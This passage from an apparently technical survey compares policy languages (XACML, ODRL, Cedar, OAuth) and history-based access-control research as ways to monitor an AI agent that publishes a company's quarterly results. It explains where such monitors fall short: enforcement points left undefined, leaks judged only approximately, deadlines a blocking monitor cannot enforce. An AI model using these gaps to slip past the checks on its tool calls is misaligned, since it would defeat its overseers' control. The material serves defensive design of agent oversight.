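XACML has a standard form for such instructions, called obligations. It splits the monitor into two programs, a decision point that evaluates the policy and an enforcement point that allows or blocks the action. The decision point can return "permit" with an obligation, such as notifying the auditors. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) requires the enforcement point to allow the action only if it understands the obligation and "can and will discharge" it.

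The standard doesn't define when a particular obligation has been fulfilled. According to one reply in *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 thread on the XACML users' mailing list, the people who deploy the system must decide. An obligation to send an email could be fulfilled when the email is queued, when it is sent or when the recipient acknowledges it. Another message adds that the decision point cannot detect that the enforcement point failed to comply.

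XACML can express "publish and notify the auditors", but the standard leaves implementers to decide when the duty to notify is done. One product might count it as done when the email enters a queue, and another only when the auditors reply, yet both would follow the standard. Cedar's limitation is different. It has no duties, so no Cedar policy could state this rule, even with correct input.

The standard also leaves open what happens when a check can't be completed. If the database of approvals is down and the policy treats the approval as a required attribute, the decision point returns "indeterminate". A "deny-biased" enforcement point then blocks the publication, a "permit-biased" one allows it, and the standard doesn't define what the basic type does in this case. The company should therefore specify a deny-biased enforcement point as well as a policy.

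Conditions based on the current time need similar care. XACML has standard attributes for the current date and time, which the surrounding software normally fills in. But if the request already contains a time, the standard requires the software to use it, so the company must stop the agent from adding its own.

An XACML policy's result depends only on the policy and the request, as in Cedar. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) calls the language "essentially stateless" and then uses obligations to give it a memory. In its example, the person who raises a purchase order may not also approve it:

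1. Alice asks to raise order 10147. The decision point permits this and adds an obligation to store a record of who did what to the order.
2. The enforcement point stores the record. From then on, it must attach the record to every request about that order, in an attribute called "history".
3. If Alice asks to approve the order, the policy finds her name in the history and denies the request. A different person with the right job can approve it.

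This is the `approvedVersion` workaround with standardized roles. The policy specifies what to record and when to delete it, and the enforcement point stores the records. This can handle rules 1 to 3. A permitted edit can carry an obligation to end the old approval's record. A permitted publication can carry the same obligation, which makes the approval single-use. The record can also include the time of approval, so the policy can check the 24-hour rule. However, in the standard's example, the enforcement point discards the records as soon as it receives the decision. If the publishing tool then crashed, the agent would have to ask for a new approval.

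Such policies are long. The purchase-order example takes about seven pages of XML. OASIS suggests that software could generate most of it from a short description of the actions, their order and who may not do both.

Rule 5 does not fit, because each history covers only one resource. When the agent reads the accounts, the enforcement point attaches a record of this to later requests about the accounts, but not to a request to email a supplier. Rule 6 is awkward because XACML produces an obligation only in answer to a request, and discovering an error isn't a request. The company could have staff submit each error report as a request, and attach an obligation to correct the announcement by a certain time. But the standard provides no check at the deadline, so a missed correction would go unnoticed unless the company built its own check.

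### ODRL duties

ODRL assigns duties to people and organisations. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines a duty as "the obligation to exercise an agreed Action". A permission can carry a duty, and as Fornara (2026) explains in a tutorial on the language, the duty can have its own assignee. The agent's permission to publish could therefore carry a duty for a finance officer to approve the announcement. ODRL has no standard term for comparing an announcement's writer with its approver, so the company would have to define its own to check that the officer didn't write it.

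In ODRL, a permission with duties holds only if "all duties are fulfilled", but the wording leaves some doubt about whether the duties must be fulfilled before the permitted action. In the standard's own example, a hotel guest who rents a film may pay at checkout, after watching it. Iannella, one of ODRL's editors, wrote in a 2024 mailing-list discussion that "fulfil" could be read as requiring payment before the film. He thought that such policies should state when payment is due.

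*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) gives a formal definition that removes the doubt. If event e uses a permission that carries a duty, the record must satisfy the following condition, in simplified notation:

∃e′ ( duty(e′) ∧ time(e′) ≤ time(e) )

That is, some event e′ must have fulfilled the duty no later than e. Under this definition, a guest who pays at checkout would break the policy. The definition fits the approval in rule 1 well, but the formula remains true if the agent edits the announcement after the approval or publishes it ten times. To enforce rule 2, the company would have to treat each version as a separate document with its own duty, and it would again rely on the application to number the versions.

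A policy writer can also state the order explicitly. In an example from International Data Spaces, a data-sharing initiative, someone may use health data but has a duty to obtain consent. A constraint on the duty uses the term `event` and the operator `lt` ("less than") to place the consent before the use. Recent formal work doesn't always cover `event`. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) turns date constraints into intervals on a timeline to find conflicts between an offer and a request, so it could detect that a permission ending on 21 July conflicts with a request for 22 July. But it leaves out duties, as well as `event`, because an `event` constraint has no fixed place on the timeline.

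ODRL easily handles the release time in rule 4. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) includes `dateTime`, which accepts a time zone, and `count`, which limits how often someone may perform an action. Its `delayPeriod` specifies a wait before an action, so it suits a cooling-off period better than the 24-hour expiry in rule 3, which sets a maximum wait. The operator `andSequence` requires constraints to hold in a given order, so evaluating it can require a record of when each one held.

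Implementers mostly have to decide where that record comes from. A draft on ODRL's formal semantics from a W3C group gives the evaluator a "state of the world" that may include the actions people have performed. ODRL thus takes some history as input, but the company has to collect it. Similarly, for rule 5, ODRL can prohibit the agent from distributing the figures, but another program must determine whether an email reveals them.

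Of the five, ODRL comes closest to expressing rule 6. It can express a duty to correct the announcement by 10:40 on 22 July. It is harder to express a duty to correct an error within an hour of finding it, because that duty begins only when a condition is met. Fornara and Colombetti (2018) found that ODRL couldn't adequately express such conditional obligations and proposed an extension that tracks each obligation's state over time. With the extension, software could report that the company had missed the deadline, but someone would still have to make the correction.

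### OAuth scopes and rich authorization requests

An OAuth scope is a short label, such as "announcements.publish", defined by the service that receives the call. The service checks that the agent's token is valid and has the right scope. The token has an expiry time, but the label has no standard place for "version 7" or "after approval". *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how a restriction can be lost between the user and the service. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, the agent receives a token for sending email, and the email service checks only that the token is valid.

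Rich authorization requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, let a token carry structured details as well as labels. The server that issues tokens could wait until a finance officer approves version 7, then issue a 24-hour token that permits the agent to publish that version. This would cover rule 1 and the expiry in rule 3. But the server itself would have to check the approval, because the token records only the outcome.

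The extension standardises a format for the details but leaves most of their meaning to each service, so the publishing service would have to compare the version in the token with the current one, check the release time and refuse to accept the token twice. Ordinary access tokens work repeatedly until they expire. Many systems also let software renew a token without asking a person again, in which case the token's expiry wouldn't limit how long the officer's approval lasts.

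Services can get even basic checks wrong. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of servers that offer tools to agents, in which all 119 tested servers that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

The table shows what the company would need for five of its rules. It omits rule 5 because, in every language, another program has to determine whether a message depends on the unreleased figures.

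| Rule | Cedar | Rego | XACML | ODRL | OAuth with rich requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval by an officer who isn't the author | Stored approval | List of events | History records | Duty, with a custom term to compare people | Check before issuing the token |
| 2. An edit cancels approval | Version number or event times | List of events | Obligation to end the record | Separate document for each version | Version check by the service |
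| 3. 24 hours, one publication | Approval time and a record of use | List of events | Approval time and an obligation to end the record | Custom expiry and a count | Token lifetime and a block on reuse |
| 4. Auditors first, then the public | Approval and time | List of events | History records and time | Duty and date constraint | Approval and time checks by the server or service |
| 6. Correction within an hour | Not expressible | Instruction that the application must carry out | Obligation, if staff submit the error as a request | Extension for conditional duties | Not expressible |

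### The case for stateless policies

AWS deliberately left memory out of Cedar, partly to keep its decisions consistent for auditors. An auditor who wants to know why the agent was able to publish can rerun the request and get the same answer. Evaluation is also fast and certain to finish, because Cedar has no loops. AWS says that in common cases the running time grows in proportion to the size of the input (O(n)). According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, application developers report that a decision typically takes less than a millisecond.

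Statelessness also makes it possible to analyse policies mathematically. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents tools that translate a set of policies into a formula describing every request they allow. A solver then searches those requests for an unwanted one, such as a request by someone other than the owner to view a resource. The solver covers all possible users and resources, whereas testing can try only some of them. AWS has proved the translation correct, so if the solver finds no such request, none exists.

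To check whether its agent can ever publish before 06:00 UTC on results day, the company could copy the policies, add a prohibition on publishing before that time to the copy, and have the tool compare the two sets. If they are equivalent, the prohibition blocks nothing, so the original policies already rule out early publication. If a colleague later adds a permission for corrections and forgets the release time, the tool would report that the copy is less permissive, revealing the gap before the agent can use it.

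Such mistakes are easy to miss when reading a policy. In AWS's example, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing app into three simpler ones. The original policy let owners view all their photos and let other users view public image files. The new version forbids anyone to view private files, so owners can no longer view their own private photos. The comparison tool reports that the new version is less permissive.

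These advantages hold only partly once the application passes in history. Two identical calls to publish can get different answers if `approvedVersion` changes between them. Cedar is still consistent, because the context is part of the request, but an auditor can reproduce the decision only if the company has kept both the call and the context. Analysis can prove that the agent will never publish when `approvedVersion` differs from the current version, but not that a finance officer approved the version in that attribute.

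Wei and Xiong argue that permissions for agents inevitably have state, because approvals expire, agents spend budgets and retries can repeat an action. For example, if two agents may each make one purchase, they will make two between them, even if the task called for only one. On this view, a stateless language leaves the state for someone else to manage. The company can keep the release time and the role checks in policies it can analyse, and put as little as possible into the code that handles history. AWS now offers an alternative called Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. Its interpreter works out history conditions and passes the results to Cedar as context, but InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support those conditions.

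## How did earlier research make permissions depend on history?

The languages above rely on another program to record past events, but by the 1990s researchers were trying to build history into access control itself. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, objected that ordinary access control does not record earlier accesses or count how often someone has used a permission. A permission needed only once therefore tends to remain active long after the task ends. Between 1997 and 2004, researchers proposed models in which permissions change with time, the code that has run, use, or the progress of a task.

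### Roles that switch on and off

Suppose a company's part-time staff may work only from 9:00 to 13:00 on working days. If their permissions come from a role, the role should be usable only during those hours. In *TRBAC*, Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari (2001) proposed temporal role-based access control, in which a schedule enables and disables roles. People keep their roles but can use them only while the roles are enabled.

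Triggers link one role to another. In the paper's hospital example, enabling "doctor on night duty" also enables "nurse on night duty", because the doctor may need a nurse. Another trigger enables the trainee nurses' role two hours after the day nurses' role, because the day nurses may have urgent work to do first. An administrator can also intervene at any time, for example by disabling the trainee role for Mary alone after she has done something dangerous.

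If two changes of equal priority conflict, disabling a role takes precedence over enabling it. But some triggers, such as "whenever role R is enabled, disable R", have no consistent outcome. If this trigger fires, it blocks the event that set it off, so it shouldn't have fired. If it doesn't fire, nothing blocks the event, so it should have fired. Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari give a quick test that rejects all policies with this problem, along with some harmless ones.

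For the quarterly results, a schedule could enable a "publisher" role at 07:00 on results day, as rule 4 requires. A trigger could enforce rule 3's 24-hour expiry by disabling an "approved" role 24 hours after an officer's approval enables it. But if the officer approves at 18:00, the agent edits the text, and the officer approves again at 22:00, the first approval's trigger still disables the role at 18:00 the next day, four hours too early.

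The bigger limitation is that triggers respond only to changes in roles, so if someone edits the announcement, another program has to notice the edit and request that the role be disabled. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues also point out in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* that the 2001 model covers only the enabling of roles, and they propose a broader model.

### Rights that shrink as code runs

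Programs often call code that they have little reason to trust, such as a plug-in. Java and Microsoft's .NET handled this by inspecting the stack, the list of calls that have started but not yet finished. A sensitive operation succeeds only if all the code on the stack has the right to perform it, unless trusted code explicitly overrides the limit. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, show how an attacker can get around this check:

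1. A trusted program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file.
2. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. It has then finished, so it leaves the stack.
3. The program deletes the file that the plug-in named. Only trusted code is on the stack, so the deletion succeeds.

Their solution is to keep a set of current rights, C. Whenever a piece of code with fixed rights S runs, C becomes C ∩ S, the rights in both sets. The plug-in has no right to delete files, so C loses that right in step 2 and the deletion in step 3 fails. Trusted code can explicitly restore a lost right, for instance after checking that the file is temporary. The system doesn't need to store the whole history, because C summarizes it.

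The company could apply this to its agent by treating each tool as a piece of code. If the editing tool lacks the right to publish, every edit removes that right from C, and the approval tool can restore it. The agent can then edit, get approval and publish, but it can't publish if it edits after the approval, as rule 2 requires. Without the explicit restoration, editing before or after the approval would leave the same rights in C, because intersecting sets gives the same result in any order.

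The model can also enforce a rough version of rule 5. If the tool that reads the accounts lacks the right to email outsiders, the agent loses that right when it first reads them. Like the Rego policy for this rule, this blocks harmless emails too. Abadi and Fournet describe their method as an approximation that tracks which code has run, not how data has flowed. It can therefore also miss a leak if a colleague pastes the figures into a chat with the agent, because no restricted tool has run and C stays the same.

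A new thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest) starts with its parent's current rights. In the earlier bank example, the trading agent would therefore start with whatever rights the advisory agent still had.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann object that history-based access control, though safe, may stop authorised code from running. Abadi and Fournet expected that few calls in existing libraries would need a restored right, but they had no measurements to support this because they had not built the model into .NET. An agent may lose rights faster than an ordinary program, because it can call many different tools in one session.

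### Attributes that change with use

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, wanted one model for ordinary access control and for digital goods such as e-books, whose sellers want to limit what buyers do after the sale. In their model, using something can change the attributes that later decisions depend on. For example, if a reader pays for each use from prepaid credit, the policy has a condition and an update:

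allow if credit ≥ price; then credit := credit − price

The company could write rules 1 and 2 and the single-use part of rule 3 in the same way, with two attributes of the announcement:

- **Edit:** add the editor to `authors` and set `approvalsLeft` to 0.
- **Approve:** allow if the person is a finance officer and not in `authors`, then set `approvalsLeft` to 1.
- **Publish:** allow if `approvalsLeft` is at least 1, then subtract 1.

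Park and Sandhu's model makes these updates part of the policy, so an auditor can read them, whereas Cedar leaves them to the application's code. However, the model leaves how the updates are carried out to the implementation, so two simultaneous publishing calls could still share one approval, as with Cedar.

The model also lets the system keep checking permissions during access. In one example, at most ten people may use a resource at once, and when an eleventh joins, the system cuts off whoever started earliest. If the agent edits the announcement while the auditors in rule 4 have it open, the edit cancels the approval, and continuing checks would let the system close the document. These checks do little for publication, which finishes in one call.

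Park and Sandhu use the word "obligation" for something a person must do to gain or keep access, such as accepting a licence agreement or keeping an advertisement open. They leave out duties that apply whether or not anyone requests access, because these would complicate the model. Rule 6 is one such duty. Even without such duties, it is hard to state exactly what a practical usage control system should do. A later paper, *Specifying a Usage Control System*, identifies continuing checks, obligations and simultaneous requests as obstacles.

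### Permissions attached to steps

In paper-based work, a signature often gives permission. For example, once a sales clerk signs an order, the warehouse may ship it. Thomas and Sandhu modelled permissions on such signatures. Each "authorization-step" lists the people who may sign, records who did, and switches on certain permissions. The step is valid for a set period, and each permission can be used a limited number of times. Rule 3 fits this model directly, with a validity of 24 hours and a limit of one publication. A step can also be put on hold, so a finance officer with doubts could suspend an approval without cancelling it.

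A policy can require one step to come before another, or forbid two steps from being in certain states at the same time. It can also require that if one step reaches a given state, another must reach a particular state too. For rule 2, starting an edit would require the approval to become invalid, although this kind of dependency doesn't specify how soon. The 1997 paper describes a framework, and Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype and working on a language for writing the policies.

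Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999), in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, developed a language for rules about who may carry out each step. A workflow is a process divided into set steps, and their example is a tax refund:

1. A clerk prepares a cheque.
2. Two different managers each approve or reject it.
3. Another manager collects their decisions and makes the final one.
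4. Another clerk issues or cancels the cheque.

The purpose is separation of duties, so that no one can commit fraud without an accomplice. A clerk may prepare some cheques and issue others, but may not do both for the same cheque. In simplified notation, the rule is:

cannot_do(u, issue) ← clerk(u) ∧ did(u, prepare)

After each step, the software adds a fact such as did(Bob, prepare), so what Bob may do next depends on what he has already done with this cheque.

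The table shows how each model could handle the company's rules. "On request" means another program must detect the event and request the change.

| Rule | Temporal roles | Execution history | Usage control | Task-based authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval by an officer who isn't the author | Role disabled for the author, on request | Check inside the approval tool | Attributes for approver and authors | List of signers and a separation rule |
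| 2. An edit cancels approval | Role disabled on request | Editing removes the right to publish | Editing resets an attribute | Revocation |
| 3. 24 hours, one publication | Delayed trigger, and a request after publication | Single use only | Approval time and a counter | Validity period and usage limit |
| 4. Auditors first, then the public | Schedule and triggers | Approval only, no clock | Attribute and time condition | Conditions for starting a step |
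| 5. No leaks to outsiders | All email to outsiders blocked, on request | All email to outsiders blocked | All email to outsiders blocked | Not covered |
| 6. Correction within an hour | Not expressible | Not expressible | Left out | Correction required, but no deadline |

### A permitted step that leads to a dead end

Suppose Ana and Ben may both prepare a report, only Ana may review it, and nobody may review their own work. If Ana prepares the report, she can't review it because she wrote it, and Ben can't because he isn't a reviewer. Nobody can then review the report, even though Ana was allowed to prepare it.

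A monitor that checks only past actions can't prevent this, because no one has acted yet when Ana makes her request. The monitor has to determine that granting her request would leave no reviewer, and deny it so that Ben prepares the report.

Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, define the general problem, called workflow satisfiability, of deciding whether a workflow has a valid plan. A plan assigns one person to each step. It is valid if everyone has permission for their steps and the assignments satisfy every constraint, such as "different people must prepare and review".

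Here there are only two plans to consider, since Ana must review. If Ana also prepares the report, the plan breaks the rule against reviewing one's own work. If Ben prepares it, the plan is valid, so the workflow is satisfiable. A single check at the start would therefore find no problem, and Ana could still cause the dead end. The monitor has to repeat the check at each request, taking into account who has done what so far. In the earlier notation, where h is the history and r the request:

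d(h, r) = allow only if some valid plan contains all the assignments in h and the one in r

Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri built their system around such a check. A planner works out the possible assignments before the workflow starts, and after each step the system removes those that no longer fit. The refund needs three managers, so if the tax office had only two, the planner would find no valid plan and report this before anyone prepared a cheque.

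To save time, the planner considers individuals only in roles that might run short of people. In the paper's example, the office has four refund clerks and a refund needs at most two. Four clerks are enough to cover those two and a spare, so the software can pick them as it goes. The office has three refund managers and a refund may need all three, so the planner works out their assignments in advance.

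### How hard is it to look ahead?

Wang and Li proved that the workflow satisfiability problem is NP-complete. A proposed assignment of people to steps is easy to check, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large case. "Different people" rules are enough to make the problem this hard, because they turn it into a version of graph colouring, where linked points in a network must get different colours from a limited set. The steps are the points, the people are the colours, and each "different people" rule is a link. Rules that only require the same person to do two steps are easy to handle.

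The hard cases in this proof have far more steps than people, which is rare in a real organisation. Wang and Li therefore also measured how the difficulty depends on the number of steps, k. If every constraint says "same person" or "different people", an algorithm can solve the problem in time f(k) · n, where n is the size of the whole problem and f depends only on k. The function f may grow very fast, but if k is fixed, doubling n only doubles this bound on the running time. Computer scientists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable.

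But if a policy can define its own relations between people, such as "has a conflict of interest with", the problem is W[1]-hard in general, which means that an algorithm of the form above almost certainly doesn't exist. Such relations are useful because separation of duties gives little protection if the two people are married to each other.

Even so, a computer can handle a small workflow with any of these constraints by trying every possible plan. With 4 steps and 20 people, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 plans. With 10 steps there are about 10 trillion, so a better method matters. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, conclude from Wang and Li's results that solving the problem is feasible for many workflows in practice. They extend those results and begin a systematic study of kernelization, or shrinking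 a problem to a smaller equivalent one before solving it.

A valid plan can also fail because someone is ill or on holiday. Wang and Li distinguish three levels of resilience to absences. Ana and Ben's workflow has none of them, since it needs both people. Suppose that Cara joins and may both prepare and review, and that at most one person is away at a time:

- **Static resilience** covers absences before the work starts. The team has this, because any two of the three can finish the report.
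- **Decremental resilience** also covers people who leave partway through and don't come back. The team has this too, if Ben prepares the report whenever he is there. Either Ana or Cara can then review it.
- **Dynamic resilience** covers people who leave and return. The team doesn't have this. If Ben is away at first, Ana or Cara must prepare the report. If Ben then returns and the other woman leaves, nobody present can review it.

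Checking for static resilience is NP-hard, and checking for the other two levels is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder. For a company with a few finance officers, trying every case is again realistic. Rule 6 makes doing so worthwhile, because an officer who didn't write the correction has to be found within the hour.

### When an agent chooses the steps

Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri assume that the steps and their order are fixed, and that someone can estimate how often each step will occur. If a step occurs more often than expected, the planner runs again. Rerunning the planner would be normal with an agent, which may edit the announcement twice or twenty times, retry a failed call, or use a tool in a way nobody planned for.

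The fixed order also reduces the number of rules needed. The tax office needs only one rule to stop a clerk from preparing and issuing the same cheque, because preparation always comes first. If the order could vary, the office would need a second rule for the opposite order. A policy for an agent has to include both rules unless another rule fixes the order.

The planner's running time can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri consider this acceptable partly because an organisation may run the same workflow tens of thousands of times, which spreads the planning time over all those runs. An agent that takes a different path each time may need a new plan for every run.

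The company can still look ahead without predicting every step, because it knows that the announcement will eventually need an approval. Suppose Dev and Ema are its only finance officers. Before accepting any edit, the monitor can check that at least one of them would remain a non-author. If Dev has rewritten a paragraph and Ema tries to correct a figure, the monitor denies her edit, and Dev can make the correction instead. This check works for any number of edits, but it protects only the approval. The company would need a similar check for every other step that depends on particular people.

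Agent-C's solver also looks ahead for a way to continue a session, but it searches over the agent's later calls rather than over the people who could do the remaining steps, as a workflow planner does. The company needs both kinds of search for rule 1, because a future approval is possible only if an eligible officer exists.

The agent may also decide whom to involve. If it asks Ema to suggest wording and pastes her reply into the document, she has arguably become an author, even though she never edited it herself. The monitor would have to record her contribution to detect that no independent officer remains. The agent should also know about the restriction in advance, so that it asks Dev for wording and leaves Ema free to approve.

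## Which rules about time can a monitor enforce?

Most of the models from the 1990s and 2000s could not express rule 6, the company's duty to correct an error within an hour. A richer language could express the rule, but a monitor might still be unable to enforce it, depending on which events the monitor can observe and what it can do about them.

### Safety and liveness

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program just before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor can't wait to see whether later steps will correct a violation, because the program might end before taking them. It must also detect any violation after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

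Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite history, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If σ is a complete run of the program and P is the set of runs that the policy allows, P is a safety property when:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ ( σ[..i] τ ∉ P )

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, and τ is any way of continuing from there. Rule 1 is a safety property. If the agent's third call publishes an unapproved announcement, those three calls already violate the rule, and a later approval doesn't undo the violation.

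A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as "The agent must eventually send the auditors the final announcement." However many calls the agent has made, it could still send the announcement later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't make the provider act.

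One history is not enough to tell whether the agent has broken Rule 5, so the rule is neither kind of property. Suppose the agent orders 5,000 boxes from a supplier before results day. The order reveals a good quarter if the agent would have ordered only 2,000 after a bad one, but it reveals nothing if the agent would have ordered 5,000 whatever the accounts showed. The history is the same in both cases. Schneider concludes that a monitor can't enforce this kind of policy exactly. It can only enforce a stricter one, such as the ban on all email to outsiders once the agent has read the accounts.

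### Rule 2 as an automaton

Any safety property can be written as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a table of transitions between them. Each event moves the automaton to its next state. If the table has no transition for an event, the monitor blocks it. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and needs two states. Rule 2 also needs two:

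| Current state | Officer approves | Someone edits | Agent calls the publishing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved (start) | Go to "approved" | Stay | No transition, so the monitor blocks the call |
| Approved | Stay | Go to "not approved" | Stay, and the tool runs |

Rule 3 allows only one publication per approval. To enforce it, the company would change only the last cell, so that publishing also leads back to "not approved".

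The monitor has to store only the current state, however long the session lasts. Some safety properties need storage that keeps growing, but Schneider saw no reason to expect that practical policies would. His monitors stop the whole program, whereas a monitor for an agent usually rejects one call and lets the agent try another. According to Schneider, allowing a monitor to do this does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

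The company can write a separate automaton for each rule and run them side by side. The monitor blocks a call if any automaton has no transition for it. But the transition tables become unwieldy when rules depend on people and times. Rule 1 would need a different state for every possible set of authors, and the 24-hour expiry would need one for every minute since the approval.

### Rules 1 to 3 as formulas

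Metric first-order temporal logic is a more compact way to write such rules. It is "temporal" because its operators refer to earlier or later events, and "metric" because those operators can have time limits. It is "first-order" because events can include data, such as a person's name, and formulas can use "for all" and "there exists".

Two operators about the past are enough for rules 1 to 3. The condition "formerly within b", written `formerly[b] φ`, is true if φ was true at some event in the last b units of time, including the present event. Logicians usually call this operator "once". The condition `φ since[b] ψ`, or "since within b", is true if ψ was true at some event in that period and φ has been true at every event after it. More exactly, if event i happens at time τᵢ, then `φ since[b] ψ` is true at i when:

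∃j ≤ i ( τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b ∧ ψ is true at j ∧ φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i )

Without b, there is no time limit. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) uses this logic for European privacy rules. One of its formulas lets a system use a person's data if the person has consented and not since revoked that consent, or if there is another legal ground. Rule 2 has the same structure, with an approval in place of the consent and an edit in place of the revocation.

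For the company's announcement, let `approve(p)` mean that finance officer p approves it and `edit(p)` that person p edits it. The event `edited` means that anyone edits it, `publish` is the agent's call to the publishing tool, and `published` records that the tool has finished. The rules are then as follows, and each must be true at every event:

```
valid  =  ∃p ( approve(p) ∧ ¬ formerly edit(p) )

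Rule 1:   publish ⇒ formerly valid
Rule 2:   publish ⇒ ( ¬edited since valid )
Rule 3:   publish ⇒ ( ¬published since[24h] valid )
```

The first line defines a valid approval as one from an officer who has not edited the announcement. If the company has several announcements, each event also needs the announcement's name.

All three rules must use `valid`. Suppose rules 2 and 3 accepted any officer's approval. Dev, who has edited nothing, approves the announcement at 9:00. Ema edits it at 9:20 and approves her own version at 9:30. If the agent publishes at 9:40, Dev's approval satisfies rule 1 and Ema's satisfies rules 2 and 3, although only Ema has approved the final text. With `valid` in every formula, Ema's approval doesn't count, and rule 2 blocks the publication because Dev's approval came before her edit.

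The table evaluates rule 2 on a morning after the release time, when Dev is the approving officer and the agent makes the edit.

| Time | Event | Is `¬edited since valid` true? | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dev approves the announcement | Yes | Records the approval |
| 10:20 | The agent edits it | No | Records the edit |
| 10:30 | The agent calls the publishing tool | No | Blocks the call |
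| 10:40 | Dev approves the new text | Yes | Records the approval |
| 10:45 | The agent calls the publishing tool again | Yes | Allows the call |

At 10:30, `formerly[24h] valid` is true because Dev gave approval half an hour earlier. A rule that used only `formerly` would therefore have let the agent publish text that Dev had never approved.

The monitor doesn't have to search the history to fill in the third column. After each event it can calculate the new value from the old one:

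new value = valid ∨ ( ¬edited ∧ old value )

At 10:20 there is an edit and no valid approval, so the value becomes false. At 10:30 there is neither, so it stays false. The formula describes the same two-state automaton. To enforce the 24-hour limit in rule 3, the monitor also stores the time of the latest valid approval.

### Why blocking can't enforce a deadline

Rule 6 concerns the future, so it needs a different operator:

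```
Rule 6:   error ⇒ eventually[1h] corrected
```

A rule that errors must be corrected within an hour of being reported is a safety property, though it would be a liveness property without the time limit. If an officer reports an error at 11:00 and nobody corrects it by 12:00, the history contains a violation that a correction at 12:30 can't remove. But the monitor can't prevent this violation by blocking the agent's calls, because the hour will pass even if it blocks all of them.

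Schneider had noticed this exception. A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping a program, because time would keep passing. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it. For example, if the company required the correction to be among the agent's next 20 tool calls, and the first 19 didn't include it, the monitor could block any other call. The agent would then never break the rule, but the error could stay on the website indefinitely.

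Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this exception into a general test. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They then compare two policies:

- After a failed login attempt, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed.
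- The system must deliver an item within three units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this. After three ticks it has no reason to intervene, since the delivery could still come in time. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent it.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if every run that violates it contains an event after which nothing can repair the violation, and the monitor must be able to block that event. This condition is stronger than ordinary safety, which doesn't require the monitor to be able to block the event. The table applies this test to the company's rules.

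| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | The agent's call to publish | Yes |
| 4 | The agent's call to publish or to share with the auditors | Yes |
| 5 | An email that depends on the unreleased figures | Only by blocking harmless emails too |
| 6 | The clock passing the deadline | No |

The edits in rule 2 don't have to be controllable. If a colleague changes the announcement in a word processor, the monitor only has to detect the change before the agent tries to publish. But if the colleague can also publish through the website's administration page, that publication is only observable, so the monitor could report a violation but couldn't prevent it.

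### Monitors that change what the agent does

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a monitor as an editor that may change the sequence of actions a program attempts before passing it on. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. If an agent leaves a file open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error, whereas an insertion automaton could close the file itself.

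Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if whatever it passes on obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeys the policy. Soundness alone is too easy to achieve, because a monitor that discarded all of the agent's actions would comply with rules 1 to 5.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that are not safety properties. The automata can enforce these other policies by holding actions back. For example, a shop may require that a receipt eventually follow every refund. The monitor can hold each refund until the agent tries to send the receipt, then pass on both, so no refund goes out without a receipt, even if the agent stops halfway.

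This works poorly for agents, which usually need the result of one call before they can choose the next. If the receipt has to include the refund's transaction number, the agent can't write it while the monitor is holding the refund. Ligatti and colleagues had already defined a stricter standard for interactive programs, under which the monitor must forward each action of a valid sequence before it processes the next one.

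The monitor must also be able to perform any action it inserts. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an action that needs a password the monitor doesn't have. For rule 6, the monitor can't issue the correction itself, because it doesn't have the right figure and can't approve the new text on an officer's behalf. But it could take the announcement off the website. The company can therefore make the rule enforceable by rewording it to require either publishing a correction or withdrawing the announcement within an hour of an error report.

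### Acting before the deadline

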